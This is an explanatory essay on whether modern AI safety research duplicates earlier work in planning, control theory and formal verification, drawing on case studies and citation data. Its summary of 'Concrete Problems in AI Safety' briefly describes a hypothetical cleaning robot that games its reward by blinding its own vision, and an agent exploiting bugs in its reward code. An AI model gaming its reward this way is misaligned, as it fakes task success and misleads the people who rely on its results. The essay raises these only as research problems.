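# How Much of Modern AI Safety Rediscovers Earlier Planning, Control and Verification Research

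## AI safety and the three older fields

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Most of its technical work concerns machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. When AI safety became its own field in the 2010s, engineers and mathematicians had already worked on related problems for decades. Operations researchers computed the best plan within given limits. Control engineers kept aircraft and power stations stable and within bounds, and specialists in formal methods proved that programs and circuits meet their written requirements.

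People have complained for some time that AI safety researchers repeat what neighbouring fields already know. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) quotes language-processing researchers who say that newcomers "reinvent" existing methods for looking inside neural networks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn of the same repetition between AI safety and AI ethics. Neither complaint is about planning, control or verification. Whether AI safety also repeats work from those older fields depends on what they had already worked out and on which research counts as AI safety.

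### A robot and its building

For a robot that carries parcels around an office building, the *state* is everything that affects what can happen next: its position, heading, battery charge, and whether it holds a parcel. An *action* is something it can do in one step, such as rolling forward a metre, turning, or picking up a parcel. Actions do not always work. On a wet floor, the robot might move forward nine times in ten and slide sideways the tenth. In planning research, a *model* of the building is a table of such probabilities for every state and action. (In machine learning, "model" usually means the trained system itself, as in "language model".) A *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to each step, say 10 points for a delivery and minus 1 for every step taken, so that quick deliveries score best.

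States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which the mathematician Richard Bellman described in 1957. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and that the robot's earlier route makes no difference. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state, possibly at random. To solve an MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually written

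E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A designer who has the model can compute such a policy before the robot moves at all. *Reinforcement learning* finds one by trial and error, from the rewards that the robot collects as it goes.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do, such as "never enter the stairwell" or "whenever the charge falls below 20 percent, reach a charger before it hits zero". If a reward penalizes entering the stairwell, a large enough delivery bonus can outweigh the penalty, whereas a specification allows no such trade-off. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) make the same distinction for systems that deal with people. They put what people value into the objective and treat what people critically need as a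 constraint that must hold at all times.

### What each older field tries to guarantee

Operations research grew out of military logistics in the Second World War. Its researchers publish in journals such as *Operations Research* and *Mathematics of Operations Research*, while AI planning researchers meet at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling. For the delivery robot, a constrained planner would look for the policy that delivers the most parcels while keeping the expected number of near-collisions below, say, one in ten days. The resulting policy is provably the best for that model and that limit, but the robot could still have several near-collisions in one day because the limit applies to an average.

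Control theory deals mostly with quantities that change continuously, such as speed, temperature and voltage. Its main outlets are *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, *Automatica* and the Conference on Decision and Control. Control engineers want a system to stay within bounds and to be stable, which means that it returns to its intended course after a disturbance. Suppose the robot is rolling at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop, so if a wall stands 1.5 metres ahead, a crash is already certain even though nothing has gone wrong yet. For Bajcsy and Fisac, the basic problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which no later action avoids disaster. Control engineers address this by computing the *safe set*, the states from which harm is still avoidable, and keeping the system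 inside it. They often assume that disturbances will be as bad as the stated limits allow.

Researchers in formal methods prove that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. They publish at conferences such as Computer Aided Verification. In *model checking*, one of their main techniques, a program works through every state that the robot could reach and either confirms that none of them lies in the stairwell or prints a route that leads there. Unlike a test, which covers only the runs that somebody thought to try, a proof covers every run the model allows. It may not hold for the real robot if the floor is more slippery than the model assumes. The method has still had large successes. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that did much to shape the newer field, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) praise the formal verification of the US federal aircraft collision avoidance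 system.

These communities overlap. Planners, control engineers and the people who built reinforcement learning all use Bellman's methods for solving MDPs. An AI safety paper about a reinforcement-learning agent therefore shares a good deal of mathematics with the older fields, whether or not its authors read the earlier work.

### How AI safety became a separate field

AI safety has different origins from the three older fields. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, outside any university, what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its original aim was to speed up the development of advanced AI. Some years later its work turned to the dangers of machines much more intelligent than people. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to academic readers. The early technical work was abstract and concerned idealised reasoners. *AI Research Considerations for Human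 Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists among the first agendas a 2014 report by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI on how to build an agent that dependably pursues whatever goals its makers set. Other MIRI reports of that year, cited in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), dealt with reasoning under logical uncertainty and with how a machine might learn human values. These reports contained little that a control engineer could use, and they described no particular system to verify.

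*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* moved the centre to machine learning, and to reinforcement learning above all. Its authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They set out five problems with the help of an imaginary cleaning robot:

- how to stop it knocking over a vase because that is quicker
- how to stop it gaming its reward, for instance by switching off its own vision so that it sees no mess
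- how to supervise it when checking every action costs too much
- how to let it experiment without putting a wet mop into a socket
- how to keep it reliable in surroundings unlike those it trained in

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" openly acknowledges earlier work in related fields. It devotes a paragraph to verification research but takes a different approach because formal verification is "often not feasible" with modern machine learning. It cites a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni on safe planning. It also compares the amount of earlier work on its five problems, finding plenty on safe experimentation and unfamiliar surroundings but much less on side effects and reward gaming.

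From about 2020, the focus of AI safety shifted again, to language models. By 2024, according to Bajcsy and Fisac, the main approach was to adjust a model's outputs to better match human examples and feedback. Stress-testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, and monitoring of models in use developed alongside it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) adds interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, and "AI control", a term for restraining a model that might behave harmfully, which is easily confused with control theory. As companies turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks, multi-step decisions, which planners and control engineers had studied all along, became central to AI safety again.

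The institutions are separate too. Much of the work takes place inside AI companies or at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Governments are also involved. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a £27 million programme that the institute runs with money from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The first round drew over 800 applications from 42 countries. Researchers share results on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, often long before a journal could publish them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes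 a community held together by forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

For years AI safety had no peer-reviewed venue of its own, but that is slowly changing. The 2026 conference of AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, took alignment papers on a separate schedule, and in September 2026 the new Alignment Journal announced its editors and scope. The journal's list of neighbouring subjects includes causal inference, game theory and dynamical systems. Control theory, formal methods and operations research are not listed by name, but the editors call the list suggestive, and one of them, Benjamin Van Roy, is a fellow of the main professional society for operations research.

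In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) compared AI safety with the branch of control that deals with people and autonomous machines. They found no common origin and quite different approaches. On their account, an AI safety researcher asks whether the system can learn every human preference that might matter, while a control researcher asks whether someone has set up the system to work well around people, and expects the designer to know how the setting operates.

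### Which work counts as AI safety

Not everyone accepts this picture of two separate camps, because people disagree about what "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out three conceptions. The one they defend includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A narrower one, which they find in how many organisations in the field describe themselves, covers only catastrophes caused by future systems. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in engineered systems and reducing the risk, so a project qualifies by its methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mainly want to include work on bias and privacy, but they also point out that a discipline's borders affect what its members think they have to read. This applies to control theory as much as to ethics.

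Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) define AI safety broadly in *AI Safety for Everyone*. Their review of 383 papers counts constrained MDPs, robustness to noisy data and formal verification as AI safety, but excludes forum posts. For their 2026 paper, they collected work from 35 laboratories and other organisations, including OpenAI, MIRI and Jaime Fisac's Safe Robotics Lab at Princeton. Fisac's background is in control. They excluded research tied to a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids, a category that includes much control research.

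Funders have also made AI safety harder to separate from the older fields. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, covers a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that had Open Philanthropy as a partner. Most of the researchers the programme funded came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled physical systems, but judging by their grants they are also AI safety researchers.

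How much of AI safety counts as rediscovery depends on how the field is defined. Suppose ten recent papers train a robot to stay within a safety limit. Eight come from groups trained in control or operations research and cite the earlier theory, while two come from an AI safety laboratory and do not. If all ten count as AI safety, a fifth of the field's papers missed the older work, but if only the laboratory's papers count, all of them did. An overall rate therefore means little unless its author defines AI safety, and individual papers give firmer evidence. The question of rediscovery best fits the technical work that grew up around machine learning from the 2010s on, whoever wrote it.

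That choice leaves out system safety, an older field that studies accidents in whole organisations. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a paper from that field, criticises AI safety for treating harm as a technical problem. System safety is more about institutions and management than algorithms, so it needs a separate comparison.

### What the older methods usually assume

Methods from the older fields usually need a known model, a written specification and a manageable number of states. The delivery robot meets these conditions if its designer keeps the building simple.

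When a robot shares a corridor with people, the model is the first thing to fail, because an engineer can measure how the robot brakes but not what a visitor will do next. Control engineers handle this by stating in advance the conditions under which their guarantee holds; for aircraft, these include the thrust that each plane can apply. Without a good model of people, they tend to assume the worst, and Bajcsy and Fisac concede that the result is often too cautious. A robot that expects every passer-by to jump in front of it will barely move. With a chatbot, engineers know exactly how the text grows, since each new word is added to the end, but they don't know how the person will read it or what they will then do.

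It is hard to specify everything a system must not do. A designer can forbid a robot to break a vase, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anybody can list everything worth protecting. Specifications for language are even harder to write. The *Science of Safe AI* report notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because there is typically no formula for them. For example, nobody knows how to write the requirement "Do not mislead the user" in logic.

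The number of possible states also grows quickly as more details are included. A robot on a floor of 400 squares, with 4 headings, 101 battery levels and a parcel either on board or not, has 323,200 possible states, which an ordinary laptop can manage. Ten doors that may be open or shut raise that to about 331 million, and one person who may stand on any square raises it to more than 132 billion. A text of 1,000 words or word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take roughly 10 to the power 4,699 forms.

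The older fields do not always depend on these assumptions. Control engineers have long designed for models that are partly wrong, and verification researchers can analyze huge sets of states at once. Bajcsy and Fisac describe two decades of progress on systems with many dimensions, much of it using neural networks. Some AI safety experiments also still satisfy the assumptions, because they use small simulated grids with a few hundred states, a known model and a one-line rule. Older results can apply to these experiments unchanged, and the size of modern language models does not justify omitting them.

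## What counts as rediscovering a result

An older result can apply to a newer paper without making that paper a rediscovery. The newer paper may cite the older result and build on it, or it may solve a harder problem that only looks the same. Four labels distinguish these cases. The delivery robot's stopping distance can illustrate all four. A robot moving at speed v and braking at rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, a textbook physics result.

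- A *duplicate* is a later result that matches an earlier one under the same assumptions and does not credit it. An example would be a paper that derives v²/2a for a robot with known brakes and presents it as a new safety rule. A special case of the earlier result also counts, because the earlier result already implies it.
- A *restatement* presents an old problem or idea again, often under a new name, without its earlier results. A paper might warn that robots can enter a "doomed zone" where a crash is certain and go no further, although control engineers know how to compute such zones.
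- A *credited adaptation* cites an earlier result and changes it for a new setting, say by estimating a from the robot's own trials on wet floors.
- A *new result on an old problem* solves something that the earlier work left unsolved or assumed away. The formula is no help unless the robot knows how far off the wall is, so a stopping guarantee for a robot that has to judge distance from camera images would be new.

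Only duplicates and restatements are rediscoveries, and neither implies bad faith. A new result is still new even if its authors missed a citation they should have made. Authors who cite an old method and apply it unchanged have not rediscovered it. One paper can contain several results, so the labels apply to each result rather than the whole paper.

### Repeated discovery in the sociology of science

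Sociologists studied repeated discovery long before AI safety existed. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases "multiples" and thought there were thousands in the history of science. Several people had independently noticed the pattern before him. Merton named Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among them, and complained that nobody had taken the observation any further.

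Merton's term covers discoveries made at about the same time and those repeated years later. The complaint against AI safety is about the second kind, where the gap is years or decades. If two groups post the same theorem within weeks of each other, neither could have read the other's work, so better scholarship would not have prevented the duplication.

A missing citation can also mean that an idea has become common knowledge. Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where an idea is so widely used that people stop citing its source. Physicists, for example, rarely cite Einstein's original paper when they use relativity. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning paper that sets up a Markov decision process without mentioning Bellman is not a case of rediscovery, because it doesn't present the framework as new.

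Critics of a young field are prone to what Merton called "adumbrationism", which is reading a modern result into an old text that only hints at it or merely uses the same words. For example, Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks, described a "back-propagating error-correction procedure" in 1962. According to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, today's standard training algorithm gets its name from this phrase. But Rosenblatt's procedure was a different algorithm, because it used improvised rules and calculated no derivatives.

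### Four questions to ask of any claim

Whether a later result repeats an earlier one depends on four questions:

1. Is the mathematical object the same once the notation is translated? Control engineers usually write x for the state and u for the action and minimise a cost, while reinforcement-learning researchers write s and a and maximise a reward. These differences disappear when someone writes both results in the same symbols. A shared theme, such as "both are about safety", does not count as a match.
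2. Are the assumptions the same? A theorem about a robot with a known model doesn't settle what a robot should do while it is still learning the model.
3. Was the earlier work findable? It had to be in print early enough, in a language the later authors could read and under words they might have searched for. Papers can sit in libraries without anyone connecting them to the problem they would solve, a situation that the information scientist Don Swanson called "undiscovered public knowledge".
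4. Did the later authors cite or use it? Answering this takes a reference check, which means reading the paper's text and its reference list. It should also establish why the authors cite the earlier work, because a name in a list of background reading shows less than a method put to use.

A later result is a duplicate if its mathematics and assumptions match those of an earlier result and the later authors give no credit. Whether they can fairly be blamed depends on how easily they could have found the earlier work. If only the theme matches, the later work may restate the earlier work or be unrelated to it. If the assumptions differ, that suggests an adaptation or a new result, depending on how much work it took to handle the difference.

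### A clear case: Tai's model

After a patient drinks a sugar solution, doctors measure the glucose in the blood at intervals. The area under the resulting curve shows how far the level rose and for how long. *A mathematical model for the determination of total area under glucose tolerance* (Tai, 1994) computes this area by dividing it into small rectangles and triangles and adding up their areas. Tai called the method "Tai's Model" and published it in the journal *Diabetes Care*.

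Suppose the readings are 5, 8, 7 and 5 units at 0, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. For the first half hour, Tai's method adds a rectangle of 30 × 5 = 150 and a triangle of ½ × 30 × 3 = 45 to get 195. The trapezoid rule, a standard part of introductory calculus, multiplies the width of each strip by its average height, which also gives 30 × (5 + 8)/2 = 195. Over the whole curve, both methods give 780. In her abstract, quoted in the blog post *Scooped … by Newton and Leibniz*, Tai counts it as an advantage that the readings can be unevenly spaced. The ordinary trapezoid rule allows this too, because each strip has its own width.

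So the object and the assumptions were the same. The rule was also easy to find. Babylonian astronomers used it before 50 BCE, calculus textbooks teach it, and pharmacologists routinely applied it to curves of drug concentration in the blood. Tai did not credit it, so her model is a duplicate. Several readers wrote to the journal to object, two of them under the title "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule". Tai replied that she had worked out the method herself in 1981, during a session with her statistical adviser. Colleagues had been using it as "Tai's formula" and wanted something to cite. By March 2025 the paper had more than 500 citations.

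Some diabetes researchers evidently needed the help, though the episode is usually told as a joke about ignorant specialists. A year later, in the same journal, Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995) noted signs that many investigators were unclear about areas under curves. Their paper, *The use of areas under curves in diabetes research*, covered the basics, including what counts as a curve and how to calculate the area under it. Merton described rediscovery as the repetition of a signal that had been lost in noise, and on that view even Tai's paper may have reached people whom the textbooks had not. But it gave them a worse account than a textbook would have, because Tai checked her model against a count of squares on graph paper and treated that count as the true area, when it was itself an approximation.

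### A harder case: backpropagation and the adjoint method

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error in the output, which requires the derivative of the error with respect to that weight. *Backpropagation* finds all the derivatives in a single backward pass through the layers. Estimating them by changing one weight at a time and running the network again is impractical with millions of weights.

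Let x₀ be the input and xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ, wₜ) the output of layer t, which has weights wₜ. After the last layer, T − 1, the final output is x_T and the error is J(x_T). Once the network has run forward, the program computes, from the last layer back to the first,

λ_T = ∂J/∂x_T

λₜ = λₜ₊₁ · ∂fₜ/∂xₜ

∂J/∂wₜ = λₜ₊₁ · ∂fₜ/∂wₜ

Here λₜ measures how much the final error would change if xₜ changed slightly. For example, if two layers each multiply their input by a single weight, with x₀ = 1, w₀ = 3 and w₁ = 2, then x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 6. If the target is 5 and the error is the squared difference, then λ₂ = 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 and λ₁ = 2 × 2 = 4. The derivatives of the error are λ₂ × 3 = 6 for w₁ and λ₁ × 1 = 4 for w₀.

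The same three formulas apply when xₜ is the position and speed of a rocket at time t, wₜ is its thrust, and J is a penalty for missing the target. Control engineers call λ the *adjoint* or *costate*, and when the time steps become infinitely short, its equation becomes dλ/dt = −λ · ∂f/∂x. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) traces this continuous form to the maximum principle of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, published around 1960, and to control papers and a textbook by Arthur Bryson and others in the following decade. Computer scientists call the same calculation the "reverse mode" of *automatic differentiation*, a family of techniques for computing the derivatives of whatever a program calculates. Backpropagation is a special case of reverse mode. Paul Werbos, in *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets*, treats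 "reverse mode", "full adjoint method" and "backpropagation" as names for the same thing.

Many people discovered reverse-mode differentiation independently. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, lists inventors in chemical engineering, circuit design and the analysis of rounding errors, and includes himself because he rediscovered it in 1987. Werbos worked it out for neural networks in the early 1970s. The psychologist David Rumelhart did the same in 1982, and his 1986 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous. In a 1995 interview quoted in *backstory of backpropagation*, Rumelhart said that he and his colleagues had not known of any precursors and that "maybe we should have done better scholarship".

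It is less obvious that they could have found the earlier work. Seppo Linnainmaa described the reverse mode in a 1970 thesis written in Finnish. He published some of it in English in 1976 but, according to Griewank, did not promote it as a way to get derivatives with little computation. The title of Werbos's 1974 thesis mentioned "Behavioral Sciences" but not neural networks. When he gave a copy to a pattern-recognition researcher in 1975, it disappeared under other papers on the man's desk. The 1969 control textbook was in English, but a psychologist would have had to look for "adjoint" or "costate" to find the method. Even Larry Ho, who wrote the book with Bryson, failed to make the connection. By Werbos's account, Ho sat on the Harvard committee that doubted Werbos's plan to train networks this way and told him to prove some theorems first.

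The assumptions had also changed. The backward formulas need every step to be smooth, but most early researchers modelled a neuron as a switch that is either on or off. The derivative of a switch is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so the adjoint method could not provide a useful gradient until researchers adopted smooth neurons. Bernard Widrow, who spent years in the 1960s trying to train networks with two adaptive layers, later gave this as the reason backpropagation would not have worked on his machines.

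Rumelhart's work on backpropagation was partly a rediscovery. Control engineers already had the same backward recursion for any chain of smooth steps. But showing that it could train the inner layers of a network was a new result on a problem that Rosenblatt and Widrow had both failed to solve. Rumelhart made much the same defence when he said that earlier discoverers had not done anything with the method.

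Writers on automatic differentiation are more critical of what happened afterwards. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Baydin and Pearlmutter, 2014) points out that the reverse mode is older and more general than backpropagation, yet automatic differentiation had had little influence on machine learning. In their longer survey, Baydin and colleagues write that the two fields were largely unaware of each other until very recently and sometimes rediscovered each other's results. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a standard deep-learning textbook's admission that the deep-learning community was "somewhat isolated from the broader computer science community" and had its own customs for computing derivatives.

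### The charge against AI safety in four premises

The full charge against AI safety is that an older result answers the problem, that the result was available, that later work did not use it, and that this slowed progress. A case supports the full charge only if all four claims are true, and refuting each claim takes different evidence.

Anyone who claims that an older result does not solve a newer problem has to name an assumption that fails in the newer setting. Saying that modern systems are large or complicated is too vague. For instance, Nagumo's theorem of 1942, on when a moving system stays inside a given set, assumes that someone can write the set down, so it would not help with a requirement such as "do not mislead the user". Stronger evidence would be an experiment in which the older method was tested fairly on the new problem and failed.

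Whether an earlier result was available depends on when it was published, in what language, and under what search terms it could be found. It was not available if it was unpublished, appeared only months earlier, or was as hard to find as Linnainmaa's thesis. A result in a standard textbook on the paper's subject clearly was. In other cases, the answer depends on who was looking. In 1980, a control engineer could find the adjoint method in minutes, while a psychologist might never have come across it.

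Checking a later paper's references can refute the claim that it ignored an older result. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Weld and Etzioni's work on safe planning, so it did not overlook that work. It might still have made too little use of it, but showing that would take different evidence. Researchers can also use older work without citing it. For example, anyone who trains a network in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, is using reverse-mode differentiation. If other papers on the same problem cite the older result, one paper's omission is weak evidence that the whole field overlooked it.

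The premise that neglect slowed progress is the hardest to test, because we can't observe what researchers would have done had they known the earlier work. The premise would be weakened if people who knew the older result got no further than those who didn't, or if the later authors rederived it quickly. Merton adds that duplicated effort is wasteful mainly on routine problems, since on hard ones several groups are more likely to find a solution and independent discovery helps confirm it.

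The history of backpropagation supports both sides of the argument over whether overlooking earlier results slows research. Hinton heard about the method from Rumelhart in 1982 but argued that it would get stuck in poor solutions. He spent more than a year on a rival approach before trying it seriously, so knowing the result did not speed him up. There is better evidence that neglecting automatic differentiation slowed researchers down. According to Baydin and colleagues, machine-learning researchers put considerable effort into deriving derivative formulas by hand for each new model, which was slow and prone to error. Bernt Speelpenning had written a program in 1980 that produced such derivatives automatically.

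## What citation data show about links between the fields

The charge of rediscovery has four premises. The easiest to check on a large scale is that later authors did not use an older result, because papers list their references. No published study seems to count how often AI safety papers cite planning, control theory or formal methods. Researchers have instead measured how old the references in machine learning papers are, how often neighbouring research communities cite one another, and who writes papers with whom. This evidence is indirect, and the reference lists of individual papers are more informative.

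### The age of references in machine learning

Many of the older results predate 2000. Eitan Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the standard work on planning under cost limits, came out in 1999, so researchers who read only recent papers would miss it.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, measured how far back authors cite. They sampled 1 percent of the papers from 1980 to 2023 in each of 20 fields, plus some branches of computer science, using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of about 240 million papers. For each paper they averaged the ages of the works it cited. The mean was 9.63 years in machine learning and 9.44 in natural-language processing, the lowest of all. History had the highest, at 14.90. Engineering, which presumably includes most control research, averaged 9.53, and the margins of error overlap, so on this measure machine-learning researchers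 cite no newer work than engineers do.

The share of old references has been falling, however. In language processing, references more than ten years old reached their highest share in 2015, and Wahle and colleagues report a decline of 12.8 percent since then. Machine learning is down 5.5 percent from its own peak, and the average across the 20 fields is down 2.2 percent. (Their abstract describes the first two figures as falls in citation age, but the results section gives them for the share of older references.)

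Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found a much steeper change in about 300,000 papers from 15 subject categories of the preprint server arXiv, posted between 2013 and 2022. The mean age of references fell from 10.91 to 7.61 years in machine learning and from 10.9 to 6.15 in language processing. It barely changed in the rest of computer science and rose in the mathematics and physics categories. Nguyen and Eger attribute the fall to the rapid growth of AI subjects rather than to bias. Machine-learning submissions rose from 696 in 2013 to 13,754 in 2022, doubling about every two years. In a field that keeps growing at that rate, half of all papers are at most two years old, so an author who picked references from it at random would cite mostly new work.

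Wahle and colleagues disagree. They divided the mean citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers to try to remove the effect of growth, and still found that the adjusted age fell by 10.4 percent in language processing. This adjustment can't settle the dispute, because growth alone lowers the adjusted age. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 while its average reference stays ten years old, the logarithm rises by a third and the adjusted age drops by a quarter.

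The dispute has limited relevance to the question of rediscovery. Rapid growth could explain why machine-learning authors cite less of their own field's past, but it has little bearing on whether they cite the one control paper that solves their problem, which would take up a single line in a list of fifty references. Age is also a poor indicator of field, since a control paper from 2023 counts as recent and a neural-network paper from 1992 counts as old. Nguyen and Eger's sample has no category for control because they took the largest category in most subjects, and for electrical engineering they chose signal processing over systems and control.

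The figures also depend heavily on which papers the researchers sample. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) covers about 71,500 papers from the main archive of language-processing conferences and journals, and puts the share of references at least ten years old at roughly 30 percent for 2014. Nguyen and Eger's figure for the same field and year is about 13 percent, although both teams took their reference lists from the same search engine, Semantic Scholar. Trends within one sample are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

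*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares citations in a branch of alignment research, the study of reward models, with those in the older field of evaluation metrics. A reward model is a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train language models. An evaluation metric scores the quality of machine-written text, such as a translation. In 2025 papers, the average reference was 3.6 years old in work on reward models and 5.0 years old in work on metrics. In the reward-model papers, 62.2 percent of references were less than two years old, compared with 46.8 percent in the metrics papers. The gap is consistent with neglect of earlier work, but also with reward models being a newer subject that has less earlier work to cite.

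Company funding may also play a part. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), based on papers from leading AI conferences, reports that papers with Big Tech funding are more insular and favour recent work more strongly. Much AI safety research is done at AI companies, but the comparison covers AI research in general, and nobody has repeated it for safety papers alone.

### How far research communities keep to themselves

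*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, June 2026) examines citations between research communities. It covers 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024, drawn from language-processing conferences, computer-vision conferences and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The study compares the citations between these papers with those expected if each author chose freely from the whole collection. The main result is that in 2022 to 2024 each community cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times more than expected.

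A program inferred those links without using citations. It compared abstracts and used sentences in which authors state, for example, a limitation of their method. When Muntakim and colleagues repeated the calculation with real reference lists, which they had for 21,633 of the papers, the range became 1.99 to 2.26. The factor for NeurIPS was 2.26, meaning that about 65 percent of NeurIPS papers' references within the collection went to other NeurIPS papers, compared with 29 percent under random choice. Language and vision researchers hardly cited each other, at 0.06 and 0.11 times the expected rate. Vision researchers cited NeurIPS papers at 1.12 times the expected rate.

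A factor of two does not prove neglect. Researchers writing about machine translation mostly need to cite other papers on translation, so random citation is an unrealistic standard. The collection also contains no conference on control, planning or verification, and the calculation ignores references to anything outside the collection. Whether a NeurIPS paper cites Altman therefore has no effect on the result.

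*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used Microsoft's catalogue of academic papers to follow references from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. These categories are too broad to pick out the older fields of planning, control and verification. A theorem about constrained MDPs could count as mathematics, engineering or computer science, depending on who catalogued it.

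*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures co-authorship rather than citation. The study used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It excluded anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people. Of the collaborations among them, 83.1 percent were within a single field, either safety or ethics. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields.

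This result measures the divide between safety and ethics, not the distance between AI safety and control theory, and none of the 12 conferences belongs to the older fields. Co-authorship also doesn't show what people read, because a safety researcher can study control theory without writing a paper with a control engineer. The split between safety and ethics is less clean than it looks from the 83.1 percent figure, because slightly more than half of the 4,564 authors had terms from both keyword lists in their papers.

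*What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post on co-authorship across 200 safety papers, describes a network that depends on a small group of researchers with several affiliations, many of whom move between universities and companies. If some of them trained in control or verification, they could bring older results into AI safety, but the post does not classify researchers by training.

### Safe control as a topic within AI safety

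Shared vocabulary suggests a closer relationship. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, which they found by searching two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and following references from 11 influential papers. They mapped which terms appear together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters. One, on safe reinforcement learning, centres on controlling agents safely under constraints in uncertain environments, and includes work on stability and convergence. They think this research "directly mirrors" the principles of control theory, and they see AI safety as an extension of older engineering practice.

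The cluster shows that safe control is a substantial topic in peer-reviewed AI safety, at least on a broad definition of the field, but it can't show that machine-learning researchers learned the subject from control engineers. The search accepted any paper that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word such as "safe", "robust" or "aligned" and met some broad conditions on topic. A paper by a control engineer who added a neural network to a familiar method could easily qualify, and that engineer would already have known the older theory. Two groups could also use words like "constraint" and "stability" without reading each other's work. The review also has no forum posts and only some preprints, so it covers little of the work that bypasses peer review, where a missing reference is least likely to be caught by a reviewer who knows the older field.

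### The references of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Reading one influential paper closely avoids most of these difficulties. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has 170 references. By a generous count, 14 of them, or about 8 percent, are to work in control theory, operations research, planning or verification.

| Earlier work | References | How Amodei and colleagues use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can be steered into or kept out of | 2 | As a model for falling back on a cautious policy that is known to be safe |
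| Planning with uncertain transition probabilities (robust MDPs) | 3 | As a way to start from a safe policy and improve it carefully |
| H-infinity control, which limits the effect of the worst disturbances, and a related verification method | 2 | As apparently related to exploring only inside a safe region |
| Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance and road traffic control | 3 | As successful work by a neighbouring community |
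| Weld and Etzioni on safe planning | 1 | As an earlier call for research on safety |
| Detecting changes in signals | 1 | As one of many areas relevant to unfamiliar surroundings |
| Model repair, which alters a trained model so that it meets a safety requirement | 1 | As a possible route to firmer guarantees |
| Planning when the state is only partly visible | 1 | To support a technical point about rewards |

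So Amodei and colleagues knew of work in all the older fields, but they gave reasons for not relying on it. They doubted that modern machine learning could be verified, and they point out that the researchers who verified the aircraft system had not paid much attention to machine learning of this kind. They still recommend formally verifying parts of a system to defend against an agent that exploits bugs in its reward code. They note that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet combined reachability analysis with methods for detecting situations a learned model can't handle. They also suggest adapting existing methods of bounded exploration to newer reinforcement-learning systems. They present most of the older work as material for future research, which suits a paper that sets out problems rather than proving theorems.

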